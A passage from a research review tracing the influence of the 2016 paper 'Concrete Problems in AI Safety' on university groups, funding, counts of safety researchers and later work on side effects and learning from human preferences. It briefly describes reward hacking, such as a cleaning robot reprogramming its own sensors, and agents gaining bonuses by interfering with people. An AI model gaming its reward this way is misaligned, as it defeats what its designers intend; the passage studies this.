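| 2020 | Dawn Song's group | UC Berkeley | General technical safety |
| 2021 | He He's group | New York University | Language models |
| 2021 | Algorithmic Alignment Group (Dylan Hadfield-Menell) | MIT | Language models |
| About 2021 | David Krueger's group | Cambridge | Reinforcement learning |
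| 2022 | Alignment Research Group (Sam Bowman) | New York University | Language models |
| 2022 | David Bau's group | Northeastern | Interpretability |
| 2022 | Max Tegmark's group | MIT | Interpretability |
| 2022 | Yaodong Yang's group | Peking University | Language models |
| 2022 | Vincent Conitzer's group | Carnegie Mellon | Systems with several agents |
| 2024 | Shi Feng's group | George Washington | Language models |

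Nine of the fifteen groups began in 2021 or later. Their late start is only weak evidence against the influence of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", because a student who read it in the first year of a doctorate could hardly have led a group before 2021. But five of the nine work mainly on language models, so the success of those models may explain the timing just as well.

At least one of the fifteen groups, Bowman's, closed in 2024, and he now works at Anthropic. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had studied AI risk among other subjects since 2005, closed the same year.

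The directory covers some countries much better than others. It lists one professor at a Chinese university and none at a German one, although China and Germany come second and third in Georgetown's much broader count of safety articles. A researcher at CHAI pointed out that the directory omits even Chinese groups that call their work AI safety.

### The Berkeley centre

On 29 August 2016, ten weeks after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley announced a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI*, 2016). The centre's director was Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and his collaborators included professors at Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan.

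Russell's stated reason for starting the centre differed from the one in "Concrete Problems". Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, quotes him as saying it would be a "serious attack" on what Nick Bostrom had called "the essential task of our age". He also hoped to find doctoral students and start training them. CHAI argues in the mission statement on its website that people cannot predict the solutions that machines more capable than humans across a wide range of objectives will find, and that some of those solutions may do irreversible harm. "Concrete Problems" had deliberately set this kind of argument aside.

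Open Philanthropy (2016) expected a centre to help build the field by making it easier for researchers to learn about safety and perhaps choose it as a career, and by letting those already committed spend more time on it. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure the subject's place within machine learning. The research topics it listed were about human values, such as how a system could infer them from text and video, or how it should handle vaguely defined terms like "health". The list names none of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

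The timing also makes it unlikely that the paper prompted the centre. Before the paper came out, Open Philanthropy had discussed supporting Russell's work several times and had made AI risk a priority for 2016, after which talks about a centre became more concrete.

Money mattered much more. Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. He had committed most of this or soon would, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new funding. By June 2022 Open Philanthropy had granted CHAI more than $17.1 million, according to *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement.

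Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation. Four of those advisers had helped to write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and they may have influenced the centre's funding more as advisers than through the paper.

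Even so, the paper soon became part of the centre's teaching. CHAI's reading list, *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials*, whose latest entries date from 2016, gives it the highest of five priority ratings. The list uses the term "reward hacking" and illustrates it with a cleaning robot that reprograms its own vision sensors. But it divides the field into its own categories, including preference inference, corrigibility (designing systems that don't resist correction or being switched off) and transparency. It puts "Concrete Problems" under robustness, next to a MIRI agenda with the same rating, so the centre's students would have met the five problems as one list among several.

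Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, explains that CHAI sent most of its papers to selective mainstream conferences because it did not want safety to remain the concern of a small, closed community. He believes that the papers helped to make safety a "respectable field within mainstream AI". This is a director's assessment of his own centre, and it is hard to check against publication figures. CHAI's researchers published 54 papers in the eighteen months to the end of 2021, while the tracker of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR lists only 57 safety papers in total across 2020 and 2021. CHAI is very unlikely to have written most of those 57, so many of its papers must have appeared elsewhere or fallen outside the tracker's narrow definition.

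### From Berkeley to MIT

Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT grew out of the Berkeley centre. CHAI (2020) announced in July that he had accepted an assistant professorship and would start a year later.

As a doctoral student, Hadfield-Menell had worked with Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine play a game. Both try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to work it out from what the person does. Because the machine is unsure of its objective, it has a reason to defer to the person, and under some conditions it will let the person switch it off. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites this work as a step towards avoiding side effects, one of its five problems, so Hadfield-Menell was already working on that problem when the paper named it.

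CHAI's announcement gives no research plan or funder for the new group. The name "Algorithmic Alignment Group" points to the Berkeley programme of fitting machines to human goals, not to the language of accidents. The group also began in a more ordinary way than CHAI did, since universities normally pay a new assistant professor a salary and some start-up money, and such a group can start without a founding grant from a donor interested in AI risk. However, MIT hired someone whose doctoral centre had depended on such a grant.

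Other Berkeley researchers took new posts in the same period. Russell's 2022 report lists six students who completed doctorates and took jobs at DeepMind, MIT, Cornell Tech, Stanford, Oregon State University and Cruise, a self-driving car company. It also describes the person who went to Oregon State as a postdoctoral researcher, so probably only five were new doctorates. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) lists four more people, who went to DeepMind, Carnegie Mellon, a postdoctoral post at Berkeley and FAR.ai, a new safety research organisation. Six of these ten people stayed in universities.

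### A fellowship for doctoral students

Open Philanthropy also funded doctoral students outside the centre. Its AI fellowship began in 2018, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. For the 2020 class, it chose 10 fellows from more than 380 applicants and set aside about $2.3 million over five years, or roughly $46,000 per fellow per year.

| Class | Fellows | Approximate total over five years |
|---|---|---|
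| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 |

The 380 applications are an upper limit on interest in safety, since a fellowship that pays tuition would attract good students whatever its theme. Open Philanthropy chose fellows partly for their interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of research, but let them decide what work would be most valuable.

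In a later version of its call, Open Philanthropy grouped many of the topics it considered promising under reward learning, interpretability and reliability. Reliability meant good behaviour on inputs unlike the training data, including inputs designed to manipulate the system. Reward learning and reliability overlap substantially with reward hacking, scalable oversight and distributional shift, three of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but interpretability was not among the five.

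The call justified this research by the prospect of systems much more capable than any human or group of humans, perhaps within a few decades, and cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to illustrate the risks. It combined experiments like those in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with a motive that the 2016 paper had avoided. The topics came partly from Open Philanthropy's technical advisers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford, so they may overlap with the paper's because the same people gave similar advice twice.

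Counting all ten of the 2020 fellows as new safety researchers would overstate what the programme added to the field, because they worked on a wide range of subjects. Dan Hendrycks studied how models perform in unforeseen conditions and how to measure whether they share human values. Ethan Perez wanted to train systems to answer questions that people cannot, which is close to scalable oversight. But Cody Coleman worked on reducing the cost of machine learning, and Dami Choi on making neural networks faster to train, more reliable and easier to interpret.

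### Public funding

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds university research, opened a safety research programme called *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* in February 2023. It offered $20 million in two rounds, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Each project could receive up to $1.5 million over up to four years. The NSF ran the programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants.

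Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for their system, explain why it mattered and test whether the system achieved it. NSF's examples of bad behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives" (a fair description of reward hacking) and unjustified confidence on unfamiliar data. NSF excluded work on defending systems against attackers, as well as projects that would improve safety mainly by making a model more accurate.

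This call is much closer to the 2016 framing than Russell's statement or the fellowship's call, since its case rests on systems in hospitals, courts and vehicles, not on superintelligence. But the resemblance could instead come from control engineering and robotics, where concern about autonomous machines prompted the programme and engineers had studied safety long before 2016.

In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. One project dealt with distributional shift in power systems, and several dealt with reinforcement learning or self-driving vehicles. Only two, one led from Harvard and one from UCLA, were mainly about systems that generate text or other content. Most of the money therefore went to research outside a narrow definition of safety.

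NSF has archived its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme and lists no further deadline for it. The longest projects from the second round could still run until about 2028. In total, the programme offered only slightly more money than CHAI had received from Open Philanthropy by mid-2022.

### Relabelled groups and groups without a label

A count of university centres would list the Stanford Center for AI Safety as new in 2018, although much of its research was already under way. An early brochure describes its team as four professors and their research groups. Two of the professors, Clark Barrett and David Dill, worked on the formal verification of hardware and software. Before the centre opened, they and Mykel Kochenderfer, another of the four, had helped develop Reluplex, a method for verifying neural networks.

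By February 2026 the Stanford Center for AI Safety had three co-directors and at least 16 other affiliated professors. Its *Executive Overview* (2026) gives an "AI Safety Connection" for each affiliate. Emma Brunskill's is reinforcement learning with safety constraints, which is close to safe exploration, and Charles Eesley's is the influence of algorithms on digital platforms and the spread of misinformation. The overview also presents 13 courses as a portfolio on AI safety, but only four have "safe" or "safety" in their titles, and one of the others is "State Estimation and Filtering", a standard engineering subject.

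There is a financial incentive to use the label. Companies can join the Stanford centre for $50,000 to $300,000 a year, and the centre advertises "brand positioning" as one of the benefits. A shared name can still change research by bringing people together or attracting students. The centre now has a programme on the safety of large language models, and Barrett, in the Future of Life Institute's *Clark Barrett* profile, names existential risk as one of its concerns. Measuring the change would require comparing the professors' papers from before and after they joined.

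The same difficulty arises with individual professors. Dawn Song was a well-known computer-security researcher at Berkeley long before 2020, and Max Tegmark was a physicist at MIT long before 2022, so their dates in the directory show when they changed subject rather than when they opened a laboratory. The groups also vary in size. CHAI, which had nine faculty investigators in 2022, and a single professor with a few students each count as one group. Krueger appears both as the leader of his own group and as a CHAI affiliate.

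Counting only labelled groups also misses a great deal of research. The CHAI researcher who criticised the directory thought it seriously underestimated academic work for this reason. NSF's first awards went to 15 universities, of which only Berkeley and Wisconsin–Madison have a group in the table, although CHAI also has a branch at Michigan. Eight of the ten Open Philanthropy fellows of 2020 had no adviser whose group appears in the table, though not all eight were working on safety.

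No published study seems to have tracked how many safety researchers universities have hired as professors. The careers of CHAI's former members offer limited evidence. At least four became assistant professors: Hadfield-Menell at MIT, Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton, Karthika Mohan at Oregon State and Andrea Bajcsy at Carnegie Mellon. Fisac's work at Princeton combines safety analysis with machine learning for robots. Of the four, only Hadfield-Menell is listed in the directory.

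## Counts of safety researchers

To count the people who work on safety, Stephen McAleese compiled a directory of companies, charities, government bodies and universities, which is also the source of the list of university groups. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he estimated that the field had about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy. An FTE is one person working full time, or several part-timers whose hours add up to one full-time job. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), he raised the figures to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs.

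Technical staff therefore doubled in three years (26% a year), and non-technical staff grew fivefold (71% a year). Part of each increase comes from changes in whom he counted.

### The list behind the estimates

For each organisation, McAleese records the year it started, the year it closed (if it did), its main subject and a single staff figure. He estimates the size of the field in a given year by adding up the staff figures of every organisation open at the time. The 2025 list has about 70 technical organisations with 629 FTEs, 604 of them at organisations that are still open. The largest entries are the AI Security Institute, a British government body, with 50, and Anthropic, with 40. He then fits an exponential curve to the yearly totals from 2010 to 2025, which gives growth of 24% a year for the number of technical organisations and 21% a year for their staff.

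He based the staff figures on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and calls the final number for each organisation an intuitive guess. In 2022 he also gave a range for each organisation, and these add up to between 99 and 558 technical researchers, with a central total of 277. The combined range is wider than necessary because its low end assumes that he overestimated every organisation at once. The 2025 list has no ranges.

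Readers found mistakes in the first version of the 2025 list, including two entries for Apart Research, one with 10 staff and one with 40. McAleese replaced them with a single entry of 30, and the total fell from 645 to 629. He still reports that a straight line fits the growth of non-technical work well and that this line describes growth of about 30% a year. These claims are inconsistent, because a straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling.

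### One staff figure for every year

The bigger problem is that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* applies each organisation's current staff count to every year since it started. It lists 30 safety researchers at DeepMind, which opened in 2010, so the model counts 30 there in 2010. One reader remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI in 2015, while the model has more than 50. McAleese agreed that the model's 2015 figure was too high and gave this assumption as the reason.

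In 2022 McAleese had assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its first year. The table applies both assumptions to the 2025 list. For steady growth, each organisation starts with one person and adds staff evenly until 2025 or until it closes. The last column gives other people's estimates, most of them from McAleese's 2022 survey of earlier counts. The figure for 2022 is his own direct count.

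| Year | Constant staff | Steady growth from one person | Other estimates of technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 25 | At most 30, from memory |
| 2016 | 108 | 34 | None |
| 2017 | 110 | 43 | About 30 |
| 2020 | 154 | 80 | About 50 |
| 2021 | 264 | 104 | Fewer than 100 |
| 2022 | 386 | 158 | 277 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 | None |

Up to 2021, the estimates that assume steady growth are much closer to those made at the time. The 2022 estimate is well below the direct count, probably because many organisations that started in 2021 and 2022 began with a team instead of one person. From 2016 to 2025, the number of researchers grew by 21% a year if staffing is assumed constant and 38% if it is assumed to grow steadily. The 38% rate is more believable for the whole period because the early figures behind the 21% rate are about three times too high.

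The estimate of 30 for 2017 comes from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In 2022 he counted about ten safety groups with about ten researchers each, or about 100 people. Growth from 30 to 100 in five years is 27% a year. His numbers are very round, but he and McAleese are the only people in the table who estimated two different years, and he presumably had the same sort of group in mind both times.

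The constant-staffing model counts each organisation's present staff in full from its first year. It shows the field growing from 56 people in 2015 to 108 in 2016, the year of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but the increase is almost entirely an artefact. Of the 52 people added in 2016, 24 belong to Steinhardt's group (9) and Krueger's (15), which did not exist yet. McAleese's 2022 post describes the dates for these two groups as "rough guesses". Another 3 belong to Truthful AI, a small organisation led by Owain Evans, which is probably also dated too early. The other 25 are the present safety staff of OpenAI and CHAI.

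The same assumption makes it unclear when the growth happened. On the 2025 list, 470 of the 604 people work at organisations that started in 2021 or later. The list adds only 46 people from 2016 to 2020, then 110 in 2021 and 122 in 2022. Some organisations certainly grew between 2016 and 2020, but the model cannot show that growth. Even with steady growth, the field had only about 80 technical researchers four years after the 2016 paper.

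### What changed between 2022 and 2025

Comparing the two lists entry by entry shows where the 2025 total came from.

| Technical organisations on the 2025 list | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Also on the 2022 list (17 organisations) | 223 |
| New since 2022 | 238 |
| Supposedly open by 2022, but not on the 2022 list | 143 |
| All open organisations | 604 |

The 17 organisations on both lists had 167 FTEs in 2022 and grew by only a third over the next three years. Anthropic and Apart Research account for almost all of that net gain. New organisations added far more staff, a fifth of them at the AI Security Institute.

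The 2022 list may have missed the remaining 143 people. It did include 80 "other" researchers, such as independent workers and participants in the MATS fellowship, and it counted Epoch AI, a forecasting organisation, under non-technical work. Without MATS, Epoch and one independent researcher, 117 people remain, including 20 at the Stanford Center for AI Safety and 18 at Constellation, a Berkeley research centre. If all these groups were as large in 2022 as in 2025, the field had about 390 technical researchers in 2022 and has grown by about 15% a year since then. If none of the 117 worked on safety in 2022, it has grown by 30% a year. Doubling from 300 to 600 implies growth of 26% a year, which is towards the top of that range.

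McAleese's figure for 2016 rose from under 50 to over 100 between the two versions of his analysis entirely because he changed his model. Under the old assumption, the new list gives 34. One reader of the 2025 analysis suspected instead that he kept finding people he had overlooked, and that the present total might be 50% to 100% too low. The 2022 list may have missed up to 40% as many people as it found, and a similar omission now would put the 2025 figure at about 850.

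The fivefold rise in non-technical work is harder to believe. McAleese counted researchers in 2022, but the 2025 list also includes campaigners (20 of them at Pause AI) and 50 officials at the European AI Office. Of the 489 people in its table, 128 are at organisations that already existed in 2022 but were missing from the earlier list, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute.

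McAleese's standards also changed for organisations on both lists. After a reader objected in 2022 that few people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge worked on safety, he cut its entry from 10 to 4. In 2025 he raised it to 25. A member of the centre replied that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of highly capable AI, which would bring the figure down to about 6. Most of the apparent growth at that centre therefore came from the change in his definition, and the overall rate of 71% a year isn't a reliable measure of how fast policy work grew.

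### Who counts as a safety researcher

The CHAI researcher who criticised the directory told McAleese that he was really estimating the number of people at safety organisations. The researcher expected the people McAleese missed to outnumber those at such organisations who do other work. McAleese agreed, and said he used the staff of these organisations as a stand-in for the field. His example of someone he would miss was a language-model researcher who splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods.

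The CHAI researcher also put the centre's technical staff at about 18 FTEs, compared with 10 in the 2025 list. In 2022, McAleese found 40 people on the centre's website, including 21 graduate students and 11 interns, and settled on 25. CHAI publishes its members' names, so the fourfold range, from 10 to 40, comes from deciding which members to count and how much weight to give each.

The number of safety researchers depends on how part-time safety work is counted. A university researcher who spends two days a week on detecting reward hacking and three on making language models run faster could count as one safety researcher, as 0.4 of one, or as none.

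| Counting rule | Maya | 1,000 people like Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of safety organisations | 0 | 0 |
| People who work on safety full time | 0 | 0 |
| Time spent on safety, in FTEs | 0.4 | 400 |
| Anyone who published on safety this year | 1 | 1,000 |

The rule for deciding who counts as a safety researcher affects estimates of the field's growth as well as its size. If a researcher moved to a safety organisation without changing their work, an estimate based on staff lists would rise by one. McAleese's 2022 post mixes two rules. He defines two researchers who each work 20 hours a week as one full-time equivalent (FTE), but also says he counts only people who work on safety full time.

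Gavin Leech tried to include people like Maya in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, written in about 2020. He first looked for dedicated researchers, whom he defined as people in or close to the effective altruism movement, whose members had founded or funded many of the safety organisations. He found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, since late 2018, and to his knowledge 37 of them worked on safety full time. A review of safety research from 2019 covered about 110 researchers who had published that year. These numbers fit the estimate of about 50 full-time researchers in 2020, with the rest working on safety part-time.

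Leech then estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. Some of their work is on the safety of present systems, and some of their work on making AI more capable also helps with safety. He multiplied each part by the proportion that might carry over to far more advanced systems, and treated this work as 80% less useful than the same amount of dedicated research. With 90,000 academics and an overall relevance of 1%, for example, the academic contribution would equal that of 180 dedicated researchers (90,000 × 0.01 × 0.2), which is more dedicated researchers than anyone had counted at the time.

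The 1% figure is the weak point because nobody has measured it. Several readers thought research aimed at another goal would seldom solve the central problems, and one estimated that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the useful work. Leech himself later wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

According to *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated in 2022 that about 300 people were working on catastrophic risks from AI. It soon raised the estimate to 400 because it had changed its calculation, not because a hundred more researchers had joined the field. The new estimate had a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000, with about three-quarters of the 400 in technical work. It was based on an average of three calculations, each adjusted to fit 80,000 Hours' definition. The one based on McAleese's list gave 267 technical FTEs, one adapted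 from Leech gave 580, and one using a database called AI Watch gave 196.

80,000 Hours now thinks that a few thousand people work on major risks from AI. It thinks McAleese's total of 1,100 may be too low because it leaves out organisations that aren't labelled as working on safety. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, the field would have grown tenfold from the 2022 estimate of 300. But 80,000 Hours doesn't explain how it reached the new number, and it says that not all of these people focus on the risk of AI systems seeking power, the subject of its article.

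AI Watch, a database run by Issa Rice, has yearly figures that go back well before 2016. It lists 9,061 positions at organisations concerned with AI risk, of which 359 began in 2015 and 627 in 2016, the year of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". This 75% rise may overstate the growth in people, because one person can hold several positions; Paul Christiano appears at ten organisations. CHAI and the Leverhulme Centre also opened in 2016, and an institution with a long list of affiliates can add dozens of positions at once. The database can't be used to count the people active in a given year, because it has no end date for 6,172 positions and lists only 32 that began in 2024. According to a warning in the database, the yearly table will only be useful in the future.

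At the other extreme, Nguyen and peterbarnett, in *PSA* (2026), argue that almost nobody works on alignment, by which they mean research on making superintelligent systems share human values or follow instructions. The exceptions they name are the Alignment Research Center, which has 4 people on McAleese's list, probably one newly announced organisation, and some scattered individuals. They say most other safety researchers do indirect work, such as testing capabilities, assessing risks or controlling systems that may not be trustworthy. Much of the 2016 agenda would also fall outside their definition of alignment.

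How trainees are counted could soon affect the totals more than any of these distinctions. Fellowship programmes may produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field a year earlier. Many will have spent only a few months on safety, and some will then leave the field. They would all be included in a count of everyone who did safety research during the year, but almost none in a count of permanent staff.

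### Safety staff at the AI companies

In 2023, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put OpenAI's scalable alignment team at about seven people. The company had more safety researchers on other teams, but the figure gives some idea of how few people there then worked on scalable oversight, one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Two of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI when the paper was new.

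A larger count appeared in March 2026, in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The columnist had asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for their numbers. When they declined, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety, including 119 at Anthropic, or about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

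McAleese's 2025 list has 85 technical safety staff across Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30) and OpenAI (15), and no entry for xAI. He based these figures on research agendas and published work, and included only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. A reader thought Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. Replacing his 85 with the 373 would raise his technical total from 604 to about 890.

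The two counts measure different things, though. Glass.ai looked for anyone who might make AI safe to use, including people who work on security or on preventing harm to users' mental health. It also included fellows on temporary contracts and people who report software flaws for a reward. But a search of public profiles misses employees who don't describe their work online.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Mint that the estimates were too low but again declined to give their own figures. Anthropic said the number "materially understates" how many of its people work on reducing risks from advanced AI, and that safety was part of all its key teams. This may well be true, but a company also has a reason to apply the label "safety" to as much of its work as possible. Without a breakdown by team and year, outsiders can't tell how fast their safety departments have grown.

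### Growth compared with AI researchers overall

No sound figure exists for the growth in the number of AI researchers. A reader of McAleese's 2025 analysis suggested that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year, which would mean that safety was falling behind. The reader cited the number of machine-learning papers, which was doubling about every two years, and OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. OpenAI's growth works out at 78% a year, but that includes sales staff, lawyers and other non-research staff, and OpenAI is only one firm and an unusually successful one.

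The size of the comparison group is just as uncertain. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* compares 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 capabilities researchers, noting that ICML alone had 30,000 attendees. McAleese considers a figure like that far too high, because he would count only people who advance the state of the art. CSET uses a more careful definition, which covers only people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems. Its June 2026 report finds about 1.6 million US job postings for such work since 2010. But postings measure hiring, and a firm that has to refill the same position three times may post three advertisements without adding to its staff.

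The number of conference papers is a rough proxy for the size of machine learning as a whole. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accepted 2.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, while McAleese's count of technical safety staff rose by a factor of at most 2.2. These figures provide no evidence that safety organisations grew faster than the field.

Safety papers at the same conferences rose more than fifteenfold over those three years, from 48 to 744. In 2022, McAleese had expected research output to grow in proportion to the number of researchers. Even if his staff figures are off by a factor of two, dedicated researchers cannot have produced most of the increase in papers unless each of them began publishing several times as many. Most of the additional papers must have come from people he doesn't count, or from work that would have been labeled differently a few years earlier.

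## What became of the five problems in later research

Counts of papers, workshops and staff mostly cover safety research as a whole. Following each of the five problems separately tests the 2016 framing better, because "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" named some problems that few people had studied and others that already had large literatures.

### A test by topic

If the paper drew researchers to the problems it described, research on side effects and reward hacking should have grown fastest after 2016, because those two problems had the least earlier work. Research on scalable oversight, which had somewhat more earlier work, should have grown the next fastest. Safe exploration and distributional shift already had their own specialists, and research on them could have kept growing without the paper.

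All five problems should also have grown more than the topics the paper left off its list. Interpretability and red-teaming are the obvious topics to compare them with. The paper gives the related topics of transparency, security and abuse one question and a few references each, and proposes no experiments on them.

The comparison slightly favours the paper, because small topics can multiply in size more easily. It would also miss any effect the paper had by making every kind of safety research more respectable, since all the topics would then have risen together.

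Better agents alone could have made research on side effects and reward hacking grow. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that side effects are much more likely in complex environments, and that an agent may have to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. They thought this might be why so few people had studied either problem.

No one seems to have published a yearly count of research on all five problems, so much of the evidence has to come from later papers and the earlier work they credit.

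### Divided credit in AI Safety Gridworlds

Researchers at DeepMind soon built software environments for much of the list. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents environments for eight safety problems, in which an agent moves one square at a time on a grid of at most ten squares by ten.

Each environment has a reward, which the agent learns from, and a hidden score, the performance function, which measures what the designers want. In the side-effects environment, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step, but a box stands in its way. If it pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it, the hidden score drops by 10. A slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent could still move it back.

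Leike and colleagues trained two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms for a million steps in each environment. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward fairly well. Both did badly on the hidden score wherever it differed from the visible reward, as expected, since neither algorithm had a way to infer what the designers had left out.

For each problem, they also named the work that had raised it.

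| Problem in *AI Safety Gridworlds* | Work credited | One of the five problems? |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", 2016 | Yes |
| Reward gaming | An OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016 | Yes, as reward hacking |
| Distributional shift | Quiñonero-Candela and others, 2009 | Yes |
| Safe exploration | A survey by Pecka and Svoboda, 2014 | Yes |
| Safe interruptibility | Orseau and Armstrong, 2016 | No |
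| Absent supervisor | Armstrong, 2017 | No |
| Robustness to adversaries | Papers from 2002 and 2013 | No |
| Self-modification | None | No |

"AI Safety Gridworlds" includes four of the five problems, but it credits the 2016 paper for only one of them, and that paper's first author shares the credit for another. It leaves out scalable oversight and interpretability because the team found them hard to express as a grid. The introduction lists the 2016 paper as one of four recent efforts, the oldest from 2014, to turn worries about AI into technical problems.

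These eight researchers knew the 2016 list well, and one of them, Krakovna, had commented on a draft of it. They had every reason to cite it generously, but they still credited older work for distributional shift and safe exploration. Their division of credit agrees with what Amodei and colleagues had written about the earlier literature, which makes it more believable than most citations.

### Side effects

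"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested penalising an agent for changing its surroundings, but explained that the simplest penalty, which takes away points for any difference from the starting state, would also make the agent try to stop other people from changing things. A better penalty compares the world with how it would have looked if the agent had done nothing. This comparison wasn't entirely new, since the paper cites a 2012 piece by Stuart Armstrong on "reduced impact", but most later methods start from some version of it.

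Two of them came out over the next few years. *Relative reachability*, from Krakovna and others at DeepMind, penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. *Attainable utility preservation*, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, gives the agent some randomly generated goals and penalises any change in how well it could pursue them:

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − (λ/N) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

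R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in situation s. Qᵢ(s, a) is the score the agent could still get on random goal i after that action, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. N is the number of random goals, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Breaking a vase changes the attainable score on any goal that involves the vase, so the agent has a reason to leave it alone even without an instruction about vases.

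In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argued that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. They therefore gave the agent a bonus for still being able to carry out possible future tasks.

The bonus gave the agent a new incentive to interfere with people. If someone in the room is eating, some future tasks involving the food will soon become impossible, so the agent gets a larger bonus by taking the food away. Krakovna and colleagues removed this incentive by counting only tasks that would have remained possible if the agent had followed a default course of action, such as doing nothing. They proved that the correction works in environments without chance events.

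All these experiments used tiny worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved from grids with dozens of possible states to SafeLife, a game with billions, where patterns of cells grow and die by themselves. Their penalty needed only one randomly generated goal. In the task with random events, their agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. But in another task the penalty removed only a quarter of the side effects, and when the team raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

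The 2016 paper's influence is clearest in research on side effects. Krakovna and colleagues credit the paper with the side-effects problem, though they also connect the problem to the frame problem, a puzzle from 1969 about how to specify everything an action leaves unchanged. But few people did this work, and four of the future-tasks paper's five authors had also worked on *AI Safety Gridworlds*.

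Research on side effects continued. In 2021, for example, Grinsztajn and colleagues published a method for teaching agents to recognise which actions they can reverse. The subject never seems to have become a large one, but conference counts don't list it as a separate subfield, so its size is hard to judge.

### Scalable oversight and learning from human preferences

For scalable oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed starting with simple control tasks, moving on to Atari games with only a few direct reward signals, and then trying tasks in which a person supplies the reward, with robot locomotion as a natural candidate. A year later, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reported results on Atari games and simulated robots. Christiano and Amodei worked on both papers.

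Their method replaces the reward formula with people's choices. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on its predictions. If the model gives the clips total rewards of r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

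P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

With totals of 2 and 1, for example, the chance is 73%. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the chance to 71%.

Hired workers took an average of 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so the 700 comparisons used for each robot task took less than an hour. People gave feedback on under 1% of what the agent did. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to write a reward formula for.

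The experiments closely fit the 2016 proposal, but Christiano may well have run them even if the paper had never appeared. The paper's section on oversight draws heavily on an informal essay he had already written.

The technique was also older. Christiano and colleagues list ten earlier papers, from 2011 to 2016, on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, and say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and others. The main contribution of Christiano's team was to make it work with deep neural networks. They cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", alongside work by Bostrom and Russell, as a source for the worry that systems may pursue something other than what people want.

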